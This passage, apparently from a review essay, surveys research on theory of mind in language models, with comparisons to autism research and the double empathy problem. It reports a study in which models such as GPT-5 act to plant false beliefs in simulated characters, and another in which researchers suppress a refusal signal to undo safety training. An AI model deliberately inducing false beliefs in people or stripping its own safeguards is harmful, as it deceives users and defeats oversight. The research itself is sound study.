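The payoffs fit a scheme in which the right response earns 50 and the wrong one nothing. If so, an employee who tossed a coin would earn about 25, and both people and GPT-5 did only slightly better than that. Beating a coin toss even slightly takes some skill against an employer that adapts, but the table makes the weaker models look further from good play than they were. DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds under the ordinary prompt, which the employer could easily exploit. Asking it to predict the employer's choice first stopped this constant shirking and raised its payoff to the level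 of a coin toss, but its predictions were no better than chance. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance.

### How choices reveal depth of reasoning

Payoffs alone do not show how a player chose. Sohail and colleagues therefore wrote down several possible strategies as equations and checked which best predicted each group's choices. A player using reinforcement learning repeats whatever has paid off and pays no attention to the employer. A player using "fictitious play" estimates how likely the employer is to inspect from what the employer has done. A player using "influence play" also considers how the employer will react to the player's own last choice. The last two strategies fit in one equation:

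P′ = P + η(E − P) + κ(W − w)

P is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will *not* inspect, and P′ is that estimate after the latest round. E is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if she shirked, and w is her estimate of the probability the employer had given to her working. η and κ determine how strongly she reacts to what the employer did and to what the employer probably expected of her, respectively. In fictitious play, κ is zero. The advantage of working over shirking is 50 − 100P′, so she should work if P′ is below one half.

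Suppose an employee thinks an inspection is as likely as not, so P is 0.5. She shirks and isn't inspected. A reinforcement learner would shirk again because shirking was rewarded. With η at 0.1, fictitious play gives P′ = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, so working is worth 5 points less than shirking and she shirks again. Now suppose that κ is 0.5 and that she thinks the employer had expected her to work with a probability of 0.2. Influence play accounts for the employer becoming more likely to inspect after learning that she shirked. It adds 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1, so P′ falls to 0.45, working is worth 5 points more than shirking, and she works.

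One such choice proves little, since she might have switched by chance. But over many rounds, the strategies produce different patterns of switching. Influence play best fitted people and GPT-5. When the prompt made the models predict first, influence play also best fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini, while fictitious play best fitted DeepSeek.

The best-fitting of a few candidate descriptions can still be inaccurate. Reinforcement learning fitted DeepSeek's choices best under the ordinary prompt, but a simulated player with the fitted settings worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. Influence play reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For GPT-5, it reproduced the work rate and earnings but underestimated the switching (43% of rounds instead of 53%). GPT-5 therefore behaved somewhat like a player who reasons about the employer's expectations,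 but this does not show that it represents those expectations.

### Rock-paper-scissors against deeper opponents

In Sohail and colleagues' second game, opponents reasoned to different depths. A level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors follows its own habits, for example by playing Rock too often. A level-1 player expects this and plays Paper. A level-2 player expects Paper and plays Scissors, and so on. The best response to any opponent is to reason exactly one level deeper, because a player who reasons further than that is countering a move the opponent won't make.

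People played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 and DeepSeek also played 40-round games against them, with the letters J, Q and Z replacing the usual names because models tend to favour some of the familiar words. GPT-5 beat the human average against every opponent, by about 1.6 standard deviations overall, and was the only group to do better as its opponents became more sophisticated. People did slightly worse as the level rose, and DeepSeek did much worse. Asking DeepSeek to predict first roughly halved this decline but did not raise its overall score, although the same prompt had helped a lot in the inspection game.

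The researchers then used another set of equations to estimate the level at which each player was reasoning. GPT-5 most often played one level above its opponent in all three cases. People did so clearly only against the level-0 opponent. These estimates leave out the 45% of rounds in which the equations did not clearly favour one level. Playing at the right level did not correlate significantly with the score in any group.

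The conditions also favoured the models. They had no time limit and received a list of the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds. GPT-5 did win, but people might have done better with a notepad and more time.

### Choosing the same word

Rock-paper-scissors rewards outwitting someone. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which both players win or lose together. Each player has a profession and sees the same four words, and the two must choose the same word without communicating. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon see "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

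- **Both know each other's profession.** They should choose "stitches", which suits both a tailor and a surgeon.
- **Only the tailor knows the other's profession.** The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should choose "scalpel". The surgeon knows that the tailor knows this, and should choose it too.
- **Neither knows.** The researchers expect both to avoid words connected with their own work and choose "bicycle".

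Fourteen models played ten such scenarios under each condition with three different prompts, for a total of 90 games per model. Each model played against a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, reached the expected word in nearly all games, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models did so in about 20–30% of games, often because that player didn't allow for the other's ignorance.

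When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models reached the expected word in 10–30% of games. With the other prompts, they almost always failed. Players usually erred by choosing a word connected with their own profession. A surgeon who picks "scalpel" acts as if the other player had the same private information, much like a child who expects Sally to look where the marble really is.

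But the failures are hard to interpret because the study had no human baseline. It isn't obvious that two people would settle on "bicycle". A surgeon who doesn't know she is playing with a tailor sees two words from her own work, "scalpel" and "stitches", and two that are not, "bicycle" and "fabric". She can't tell which of the last two the other player will consider neutral. The researchers also told players that they would win by choosing the same word, whatever it was, but counted a match as a full success only if it was on the word they expected.

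Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage too, because it had written the scenarios. It also judged the models' written reasoning, including its own. Each percentage for a given model, condition and prompt comes from only ten games, so 10–30% means one to three games. Rocca and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and plan to test pairs of people. For now, the most informative comparison is between conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trouble when neither player knew the other cannot come from misunderstanding the basic rules, because it followed the same rules almost perfectly in the other two conditions.

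### Creating a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested the gap between prediction and action more directly by presenting the same situations as both questions and tasks. In the tasks, a model has to make Sally look in the wrong place rather than predict where she will look. It can move objects and send characters from room to room, and the characters believe what they have seen. For example, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room by sending both of them there, sending Liam out and then moving Ava elsewhere.

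Six models attempted 600 tasks, 440 of which involved false beliefs. The table gives the share of those 440 that four of the models passed in each form. In the question form, a model had to answer every question about a situation correctly to pass.

| Model | Answering questions | Taking action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
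| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 did worst of the four models at answering the questions but was by far the best at acting. It passed the action form of 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. This supports Riemer and colleagues' claim with much stronger models than theirs. Slater and colleagues could not explain why GPT-5 differed, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in action form.

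GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who did the tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen. But its success rate on false-belief tasks varied about twice as much as the participants' did across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The setting doesn't change a task's logic, so the wording probably still affected GPT-5's choices. The characters were also unusually easy to manage, since they went wherever they were told and never acted on their own.

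Some researchers are now trying richer settings. The benchmark *EnactToM* (2026), for instance, tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which control a body in a physical or simulated space. The failures reported here may not last, since GPT-5 did much better than models only slightly older.

### Autistic adults in strategic games

None of these studies compared the models with autistic people. But researchers were using strategic games to study autism long before anyone tested chatbots with them, and some of their methods are closely related. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) started from the problem that nested reasoning about another player can continue indefinitely. Real players must stop somewhere, so a good player has to estimate where the other one stops. They showed how to infer a player's depth of reasoning from a series of choices.

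*Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind* (Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to autistic adults playing a stag hunt. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* (Kishida, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules. The participant and a computer-controlled partner take turns moving around a board. Either can catch a rabbit alone for a small reward, but catching the stag, which earns more, requires both. A player loses points for every move that catches nothing, so chasing the stag with an uncooperative partner leads to losses. The participant has to judge from the partner's moves whether it is likely to help.

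Yoshida and colleagues separated two abilities that affect the score. The ability to infer the sophistication of a partner's strategy was related to the severity of a participant's autistic symptoms, while the ability to plan several moves ahead was related to general intellectual ability and not to symptom severity. Two autistic adults could therefore get the same low score for different reasons, one because he misjudged his partner and the other because she planned her route to the stag poorly. The group average would describe neither of them, and a model with that score need not resemble any autistic player.

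A later study complicates this picture of variation. Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, had 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults play against four programs. Participants believed they were playing hide-and-seek with a person in half the games and choosing between slot machines in the other half, but the programs were the same in both.

Autistic participants did better than non-autistic ones against a program that learned their habits but did not reason about their beliefs. They did worse against programs that reasoned about their beliefs, but only when everyone thought the opponent was a person. In the slot-machine version, the two groups did equally well against those programs, because non-autistic participants lost the advantage they got from thinking they were competing with someone. The apparent difference between the groups therefore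 depends on the opponent and on what researchers tell participants about it.

The autistic participants also used a narrower range of strategies than the non-autistic ones. A single strategy, which Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues call "influence learning", described most of their choices. This doesn't contradict Yoshida and colleagues, because people can use the same strategy with different success. As in the L'Aquila study, none of the autistic participants had an intellectual disability or a language impairment.

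Sohail and colleagues use the same name, "influence learning", for the equation that best fitted GPT-5 in the inspection game. The shared name is not evidence that GPT-5 plays more like autistic people than non-autistic people, because the equation also best fitted Sohail and colleagues' human participants. They had excluded anyone with a history of neurological or psychiatric disorders, which probably kept out most autistic people. The two papers also interpret the strategy differently. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues treat it as falling short of full reasoning about another mind, whereas Sohail and colleagues treat it as a sign of sophisticated reasoning. A direct comparison would have to report the results for each opponent separately, since an average across all four programs in the hide-and-seek study would have hidden the one against which the autistic participants did better.

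## Whether correct answers come from representing other minds

When a language model correctly predicts where Sally will look in a false-belief test, the answer alone does not show that the model represents what she believes. A respondent can pass the test by a shortcut, just as a simple program can play rock-paper-scissors well without representing anyone's mind. To find out whether a model represents beliefs, researchers first have to decide what representing a mind involves, which psychologists and philosophers have disputed for decades.

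### Rival accounts of mentalizing

According to theory-theory, people understand each other by applying everyday knowledge of how minds work. They know, for instance, that seeing something usually leads to believing it, and that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing* contrasts this with simulation theory, which holds that people use their own minds as the model. To predict where Sally will look, they imagine that they had left the room as she did and notice where they would look. In its purest form, simulation requires no general knowledge about minds.

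Different evidence would support each account. A language model that has a theory of minds should be able to apply it in unfamiliar settings and use it to infer what someone probably believed or wanted from what they did. If a model instead simulates other minds, the components that produce its own choices should also produce its predictions of other people's choices, so altering those components should change both. The simulation account is hard to test because a model's answers depend on the role it is playing, which makes it unclear which choices are its own.

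Interactionists, such as the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, think both accounts exaggerate how much people infer. If a friend holds out a cup, you see from her movement that she wants you to take it, and your response affects what she does next. On this view, false-belief stories test how well someone understands people as an onlooker, a skill people seldom need. Evidence about a model would have to come from live exchanges, and some interactionists doubt that a system without a body could take part in them in the relevant way.

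The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that some apparent mentalizing is "submentalizing", meaning general mental processes that produce the same behaviour without representing anyone's mental states. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* illustrates this with an experiment in which people counted dots on the walls of a pictured room. If two dots were on the left wall and one on the right, people were slower to answer "three" when a human figure in the picture faced left and so could "see" only two. Some psychologists concluded that people automatically track what others see. Heyes replied that people may be slower because the figure's head and body draw their attention to one side, as an arrow would.

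Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* used a device that hid the dots from the figure without changing which way it faced. The researchers found no evidence that people were tracking what the figure could see, and suggested that general processes might explain all such "automatic mentalizing". In *Beyond avatars and arrows*, researchers replaced the human figure with an unfamiliar object that had a front, and varied whether participants thought it was alive. Neither having a front nor seeming alive was enough to produce the effect, so the results supported neither side.

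If a language model answers questions about beliefs by submentalizing, the components that produce its correct answers should perform the same function in tasks that involve no minds.

### Testing GPT-4o for a theory of minds

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, as theory-theory describes. GPT-4o's ideas about people could be odd and unlike a human's, as long as it applied them consistently.

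In their first set of problems, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason believed each container held, what it really held and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. They tested all 243 combinations. Someone who weighs beliefs, desires and effort should walk to the basket only if he believes that the basket holds fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

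GPT-4o's predictions matched this rule better than they matched simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. That was an easy test, because the full rule chooses the box about 85% of the time. But the predictions also matched the full rule better than they matched a rule that always chose the box, so GPT-4o must have predicted some of the crossings correctly.

The researchers then rewrote every problem so that Jason is at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours, so he can see only one. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. If the answers came from a causal model of minds, they should match across the two settings, with correlations close to 1. For predictions of what Jason would do, the correlation was only 0.48.

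GPT-4o also had to reason backwards from Jason's action. The correlation between the settings was 0.78 when it inferred his beliefs, 0.18 when it inferred his desires, and 0.39 when it inferred both together. Its inferences about beliefs therefore transferred fairly well between the settings, but those about desires hardly transferred.

A final test compared forward and backward reasoning within one setting, using a form of Bayes' rule:

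P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m)

Suppose GPT-4o gives a 90% chance that Jason will cross the room if he thinks the box holds only oranges, which he dislikes, and a 10% chance if he thinks it holds apples. If both beliefs were equally likely beforehand, then seeing him cross should make GPT-4o 90% confident that he expected oranges. The researchers calculated what GPT-4o should infer from its own predictions and compared this with what it did infer. They also used a more lenient test, which counted a mental state inferred from an action as consistent if GPT-4o, given that state, predicted the same action. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both tests.

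An earlier version of the study, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for the film festival. On the Bayesian test, the correlation was 0.03 for beliefs, 0.57 for desires and 0.13 for both. On the lenient test, GPT-4o was consistent 81% to 89% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", which is too strong given the 0.57 correlation for desires.

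The lenient test also had a flaw that makes 81% look worse than it is. Under the human-like rule, someone who likes both genres has no reason to wait for the later film, so if he does wait, no belief can explain his choice. One in six of the questions about beliefs has this problem, so even a perfectly consistent reasoner following that rule could score no more than about 83%. GPT-4o's ceiling may have been different, because its predictions did not follow the rule exactly. The study also didn't test how consistent people are across the two settings, and many people would walk 50 steps for an apple but not wait an hour and a half for a romance.

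The poor transfer between settings is the stronger result, and it fits what happens when researchers alter familiar false-belief stories. But it concerns one model, released in May 2024 and tested that November. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to do similarly but left the question open. De Haan and colleagues found that newer models are more robust to altered stories, and GPT-5 could deliberately create false beliefs in Slater and colleagues' tasks, but neither study tested whether a model can apply the same theory in both directions. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), researchers told 16 image-and-text models how many levels deep to reason about a partner, but this did not reliably change how the models acted. So some newer systems also fail to connect what they infer with what they do, but none of these studies repeated the transfer and consistency tests on a current leading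 model.

### Swapping parts of two stories

Researchers can learn more about how a model arrives at an answer by examining its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Their main method is to run the model on two stories and copy part of this activity from one run into the other. If copying one small part changes the answer in a predictable way, that part carries the relevant information.

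Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method mainly on a version of Llama 3. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, the drinks are new and Carla comes first, pouring tea.

The researchers copied the activity at the end of the question from the second story into the first. When they copied it from a middle stage of processing, the answer to the first story changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer was the wrong answer to both stories, but it was the first drink mentioned in the first story, as tea was in the second. The copied activity must therefore have carried something like "the drink mentioned first" and not the word "tea". When the researchers copied activity from a later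 stage, the answer changed to "tea".

Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy left on the coat and another kept to find it later. The model attaches a marker to each combination of character, object and contents, and uses a matching marker to retrieve the right contents when asked a question. If a story states that one character can see what another is doing, a further lookback brings in information about the character being watched.

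This is good evidence that the model did more than repeat a memorised answer, because it kept track of which character had which information. The stories were very simple, though, and the researchers analysed only examples that the model answered correctly. The mechanism also does not explain why Carla would do anything with her coffee, and a full theory of mind has to connect what she believes with what she wants and does.

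### A shared slot for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han asked how a model keeps what a character believes apart from what is true. They used statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that several open models use a shared slot for the believed colour and the real colour, rather than storing each in a separate place. The models had 7 to 14 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards.

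The researchers first identified the part of a model's activity that determined which colour it gave when completing a sentence about Anna's belief. Copying this part from an example with another colour changed the answer to that colour. But the same part also controlled answers about reality, with about 90% of its usual effect. The researchers call it a value slot because it holds a colour without determining whether the colour is believed or real.

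The selection happens where the model processes the question. There the researchers found a second part, which they call a router. They took its activity from a statement about a different object in a different colour, such as a belief that a box is green, and copied it into a question about the cup. The model then answered with the cup's own believed colour, not "green", as it should have if the router carried a colour. A separate router made the model answer with the cup's real colour. Both routers had these effects in every case tested.

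Copying activity can force a model to behave in ways it normally wouldn't, so the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs. In one model, removing the belief router cut accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using the router during ordinary runs.

In another test, Anna painted a cup one colour, Ben painted it another, and Carol saw only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases, so the model was not simply choosing the last colour mentioned. Steele and colleagues therefore show how a model can represent that someone's information differs from reality. But the model only had to name colours in a few sentence patterns, and the researchers did not ask it to predict what Anna or Carol would do.

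### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues tested the prediction that follows from submentalizing. They wrote matched problems about beliefs, photographs and short computer programs. In all three, one thing changes and another either changes with it or stays as it was. For example, Alice may not know that a food truck has moved, and a photograph may still show it in its old place. In the programming language Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list gives the new values.

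The researchers studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step. One of their two models, a version of Qwen, has 1,920 of them. For each head, they measured how much the answer changed when they copied that head's output between stories. One group of heads responded to whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. A mostly separate group, later in the processing, retrieved the answer. The first group was much the same in all three kinds of problem, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

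The signals were also partly interchangeable. The researchers measured how the activity of these heads differed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, and added that difference while the model was answering a question about a belief. This shifted the answer towards the outdated location slightly more than the equivalent signal from belief stories did. The signal from computer code had about 75% as much effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as belief signals had 68% of the usual effect on photographs and 36% on code.

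The result partly fits submentalizing, because the same process also works where there are no minds. But a general process can still represent a belief when it is applied to one. People use the same arithmetic to count coins and friends. Heyes argues that in the dot experiment, a figure's posture draws people's attention without their working out what the figure sees. The models in these studies track what particular characters have seen, which is closer to mentalizing. Sahin and colleagues accept that the models may also have circuits specific to beliefs, and that the regular structure of their stories could still have allowed some abstract shortcut.

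The finding also counts against a simple comparison with autism. Autistic children generally did better on Zaitchik's photograph task than on false-belief tasks. If a model uses the same heads for both, damage to those heads should impair both. To show that a model fails as those children did, a researcher would have to find one that handles photographs well but has trouble with beliefs.

### Giving the bookkeeping to a program

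In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave part of the task to an ordinary computer program and measured how much the model's score improved, without looking inside the model. A large improvement suggests that the model had been doing that part poorly.

Their system has a language model turn a story into a list of actions such as "move", "open" and "tell". A program then applies fixed rules to each action, rejects impossible ones and keeps a record of where everything is. The language model reads this record and answers the question. On a test about people moving around a house, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88%, compared with 82.5% for people. On another, about several people acting and talking, it rose from 42% to 89%, compared with 93.5% for people. With the list of actions but not the checked record, GPT-4o scored 77% on the first test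 and 80% on the second.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mostly for poor reading and bookkeeping, and much less for poor reasoning about beliefs. But the bookkeeping itself involved some mentalizing, because the program's rules cover who has seen an object and who has heard a remark, and working that out is a large part of a false-belief task. A child given a complete list of what Sally had and had not seen would also find the question much easier.

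Most of the improvement on the household test came from questions about goals, which people usually infer from a series of actions. The program raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions from 44% to 86%, and its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 85% to 91%.

Some errors remained even when the record was correct. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips, whereas most people would conclude that she wanted something else. The researchers inspected 40 remaining errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations and 13 to a faulty record. Faulty records explain much of the original gap, but in Karen's story GPT-4o needed to infer what she wanted from what she saw and did.

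### Models that deny having minds

Chatbots often deny having feelings when asked. If understanding oneself and understanding others depend on the same ability, training a model to deny having a mind might also make it worse at understanding people. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) investigated this in three small open models from Meta and Google in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing unsafe requests, which undid much of the effect of safety training. They then compared each model's answers with those it gave before the change.

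The altered models rated themselves much higher on consciousness, agency and feeling. They also rated other things as having more of a mind than before, by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for chatbots and 1.6 points for animals. But their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. On one test, accuracy was about four percentage points lower than with safety training intact. That drop was close to the usual threshold for significance, so a small effect remains possible.

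Further evidence came from comparing a version of Llama 3 before and after it was trained as an assistant. After the training, the activity associated with attributing minds to non-human things pointed more strongly away from the activity associated with safety, but the relation between safety and theory of mind did not change on average across the network. The training seems to have taught the model to treat claims about non-human minds as unsafe without much affecting its ability to answer questions about people.

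A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is therefore poor evidence about how well it tracks what others believe. It is also poor evidence about whether the model has feelings, since suppressing one signal can change the answer. These results also don't support the assumption, which Yergeau criticises, that people who supposedly misread others must also be unreliable when they describe their own minds. Kim and colleagues did not study people, and the models' descriptions of themselves depended on a kind of training that no person has had.

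### Working out what others feel

According to one comparison, autistic people and language models can both give correct social answers, but they reach them by explicit reasoning, whereas non-autistic people rely on intuition. This is subtler than the claim that both lack a theory of mind.

Research on compensation gives this idea some support in humans. The psychologists Lucy Livingston and Francesca Happé look for compensation in people whose social behaviour is better than one would expect from their underlying difficulties. With colleagues, they studied autistic adolescents who did poorly on the animated triangles test but showed good social skills during a clinical assessment. Compared with adolescents who did poorly on both, this group had higher IQs and better executive function, and reported more anxiety.

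This begins to address a problem with the original deficit account, whose defenders explained away every passing score as compensation. If people compensate, success should depend more on general reasoning and cause more strain, and researchers can measure both. But the method assumes that the triangles test measures theory of mind. If it doesn't, some of the adolescents with good social skills may have understood people well and had nothing to compensate for.

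In a later study, Livingston, Happé and Punit Shah asked autistic and non-autistic adults to describe their social strategies. Some followed simple rules, such as laughing when others laughed, which the researchers call shallow compensation. Some used logic and patterns from past experience to work out what somebody was thinking, which they call deep compensation. Many found this exhausting, and some said it had hidden their need for support. Non-autistic participants with social difficulties described similar strategies, so compensation is not unique to autism.

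Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who is autistic, gives a detailed account of such reasoning in *Thinking in Pictures* (1995). She describes relying on logic because she lacks social intuition, and consulting a mental library of past experiences, films and newspaper stories to decide how to behave. She compares this to a computer program. Her account shows that someone can come to understand other people by reasoning. It cannot show how autistic people in general think, and many do not think in pictures as she does.

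### The eye-movement studies

The claim that autistic people have to reason where others use intuition depends on such an intuition existing. Psychologists often distinguish explicit from implicit mentalizing. *Measuring Mentalizing Ability* describes the explicit form as slow, deliberate and flexible, and notes that people do it less well while holding other things in mind. The implicit form is supposed to be fast and efficient but inflexible. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* gives the example of a table tennis doubles player who adjusts to a partner's movements without thinking about it.

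In 2009, Atsushi Senju, Uta Frith and colleagues tested for an implicit understanding of false beliefs in adults with Asperger syndrome who could pass ordinary false-belief tests. These adults and a non-autistic group watched films, without being asked any questions, in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes and then removed it while a woman was looking away. Before the woman reached for the ball, the non-autistic adults tended to look towards the box where she should have expected it to be, but the adults with Asperger syndrome did not. Senju and colleagues concluded that the adults with Asperger syndrome could reason about false beliefs when asked but did not track them spontaneously.

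The result became important evidence for compensation, but in 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four such looking tasks with adults from the general population and mostly failed. If the effect is unreliable in people who supposedly track beliefs automatically, its absence in a small autistic group means much less. Where the effect does appear, submentalizing may explain it, since the woman's movements may affect what viewers notice and remember. Autistic and non-autistic people may still differ in spontaneous mentalizing, but these studies are weak evidence that one group has an intuition the other lacks.

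### Explicit reasoning in language models

The comparison also has a weakness on the model's side. Prakash, Steele, Sahin and their colleagues all studied models that answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Those models therefore did not track beliefs through the step-by-step deliberation that Grandin describes.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that writing out intermediate steps does not reliably help reasoning models with theory of mind, even though those steps make them look like a better match. It compared five reasoning models with four others on three tests. The reasoning models did better on *ToMBench*, worse on a test based on conversations, and mostly worse on a test with nested beliefs. On the nested beliefs test, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

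Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but part of the effect may come from their limit of 2,048 tokens on most answers. One model's errors were concentrated in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length at which that limit would cut them off. Forcing the smallest reasoning model to answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48% to 71%, which suggests that it had been reaching the limit before it answered. The models also did better without a list of possible answers, apparently because they had been comparing the options instead of working through the story. These results contrast with de Haan and colleagues' findings on altered stories, so written reasoning may help with some kinds of problems and not others.

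People and models can both reach the usual answer by explicit reasoning, so the comparison is accurate on this point, but the similarity is very general. A non-autistic diplomat preparing to negotiate with people from an unfamiliar culture also works out explicitly what they will think.

The routes also develop differently. An autistic child who learns to compensate has been among other people since birth and finds out, often painfully, which of her guesses were wrong. She has to apply what she learns during conversation, while following a face and a voice and with only a moment to reply. Noise and tiredness make this harder. A language model learns from text written by other people, and extra reasoning takes computing time but does not tire it.

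People also have reasons to compensate, such as making friends, keeping a job or avoiding bullying. Grandin built her library of examples partly to avoid embarrassment. A reasoning model, by contrast, writes out its steps because training rewarded outputs that led to correct answers. An autistic person who stops compensating among friends may still understand them well, and may stop only because they are glad to rest.

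## The double empathy problem and misunderstanding between people and models

Researchers use tests such as Sally-Anne to look for the cause of a misunderstanding inside one person. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, the cause is not in just one of them. He called the failure the "double empathy problem" because both people have it. The idea has become a leading alternative to the deficit account. It may seem to extend to chatbots, since people and chatbots often appear to misread each other too.

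### Milton's argument

Milton's five-page essay reports no experiment. Milton argues that people create the subtext of a social situation as they interact. Psychologists often say that autistic people miss the subtext, which assumes that it is already there, fixed by rules that most people know. But if one colleague tells another that they must have lunch sometime, the remark becomes an invitation or a pleasantry partly through how the other responds. If the two understand it differently, it isn't obvious that only one of them got it wrong.

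Non-autistic people are usually good at guessing what other non-autistic people think and feel, and psychologists credit them with empathy or theory of mind. But according to Milton, their guesses about autistic people are "often wildly inaccurate". Autistic people often experience this guessing as invasive, especially when their corrections are ignored.

Milton defines the problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity" between two people with different dispositions, which gets worse the more differently they perceive the social world. The breakdown is more of a shock to the non-autistic person, who rarely experiences it, while for the autistic person it is routine and often traumatic. The non-autistic person can also relieve the shock by deciding that the other person's autism caused the breakdown, which leaves the autistic person with the blame.

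Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into how non-autistic people see things, and that this has biological as well as social causes. But the essay argues that the lack of insight is mutual, and that it isn't a deficit measured against some ideal of normal social life. Milton adds that many autistic people know more about non-autistic society than non-autistic people know about them, perhaps because autistic people need that knowledge to survive in it. Non-autistic people have little need to understand an autistic person unless they are close to one.

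If Milton is right, then contrary to the mindblindness account, a failed conversation does not show which person failed. We would also expect non-autistic people to misread autistic people often, and mixed pairs to have more trouble than pairs of similar people. Many researchers also expect two autistic people to understand each other well, but that follows only if autistic people have a similar outlook, which is a large assumption for such a broad category.

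There is decent evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, showed adults from the general population videos of autistic and non-autistic people describing emotional events. The viewers were significantly worse at tracking the autistic narrators' emotions, especially happiness and sadness. The evidence comparing matched pairs (both autistic or both non-autistic) with mixed pairs is much less clear.

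### Stories passed along a chain

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues used a version of the game Telephone to test how well autistic and non-autistic people pass on information. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on through eight people. The 72 participants formed three autistic chains, three non-autistic chains and three in which autistic and non-autistic people alternated. The autistic chains kept about as much of the story as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost details faster, and people in them reported less rapport with their partners.

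This was what Milton's argument seemed to predict, but the effective sample was smaller than the 72 scores in the original regression. People can pass on only what they have heard, so one poor retelling near the start lowers every later score in the chain, but the regression treated the scores as independent. With only three mixed chains, one or two weak early retellings could have produced much of the difference.

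In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. Each chain of six people passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. The researchers told about two thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Their analysis accounted for scores in the same chain being related.

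This time, the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The researchers compared a statistical model that included the type of chain with one that ignored it. The data favoured the model that ignored it by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. This is positive evidence that the type of chain mattered little, which is stronger than finding no significant difference.

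On the fictional story, the fitted curves show autistic chains losing about 12.6 of 30 points between the first person and the sixth, compared with about 9.5 for non-autistic chains. Nobody had predicted this difference and it was only just significant (p = 0.042), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Participants also rated their rapport on a scale from 0 to 500. People telling the story gave ratings about 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, and 33 points higher than in autistic ones. For listeners, these differences were about 22 and 21 points, and the second was just short of statistical significance. By these estimates, listeners' ratings in autistic and mixed chains differed by less than two points, although Crompton and colleagues write that people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype. Ratings were 18 to 20 points higher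 when people were told about each other's diagnoses, but this difference was statistically significant only for listeners.

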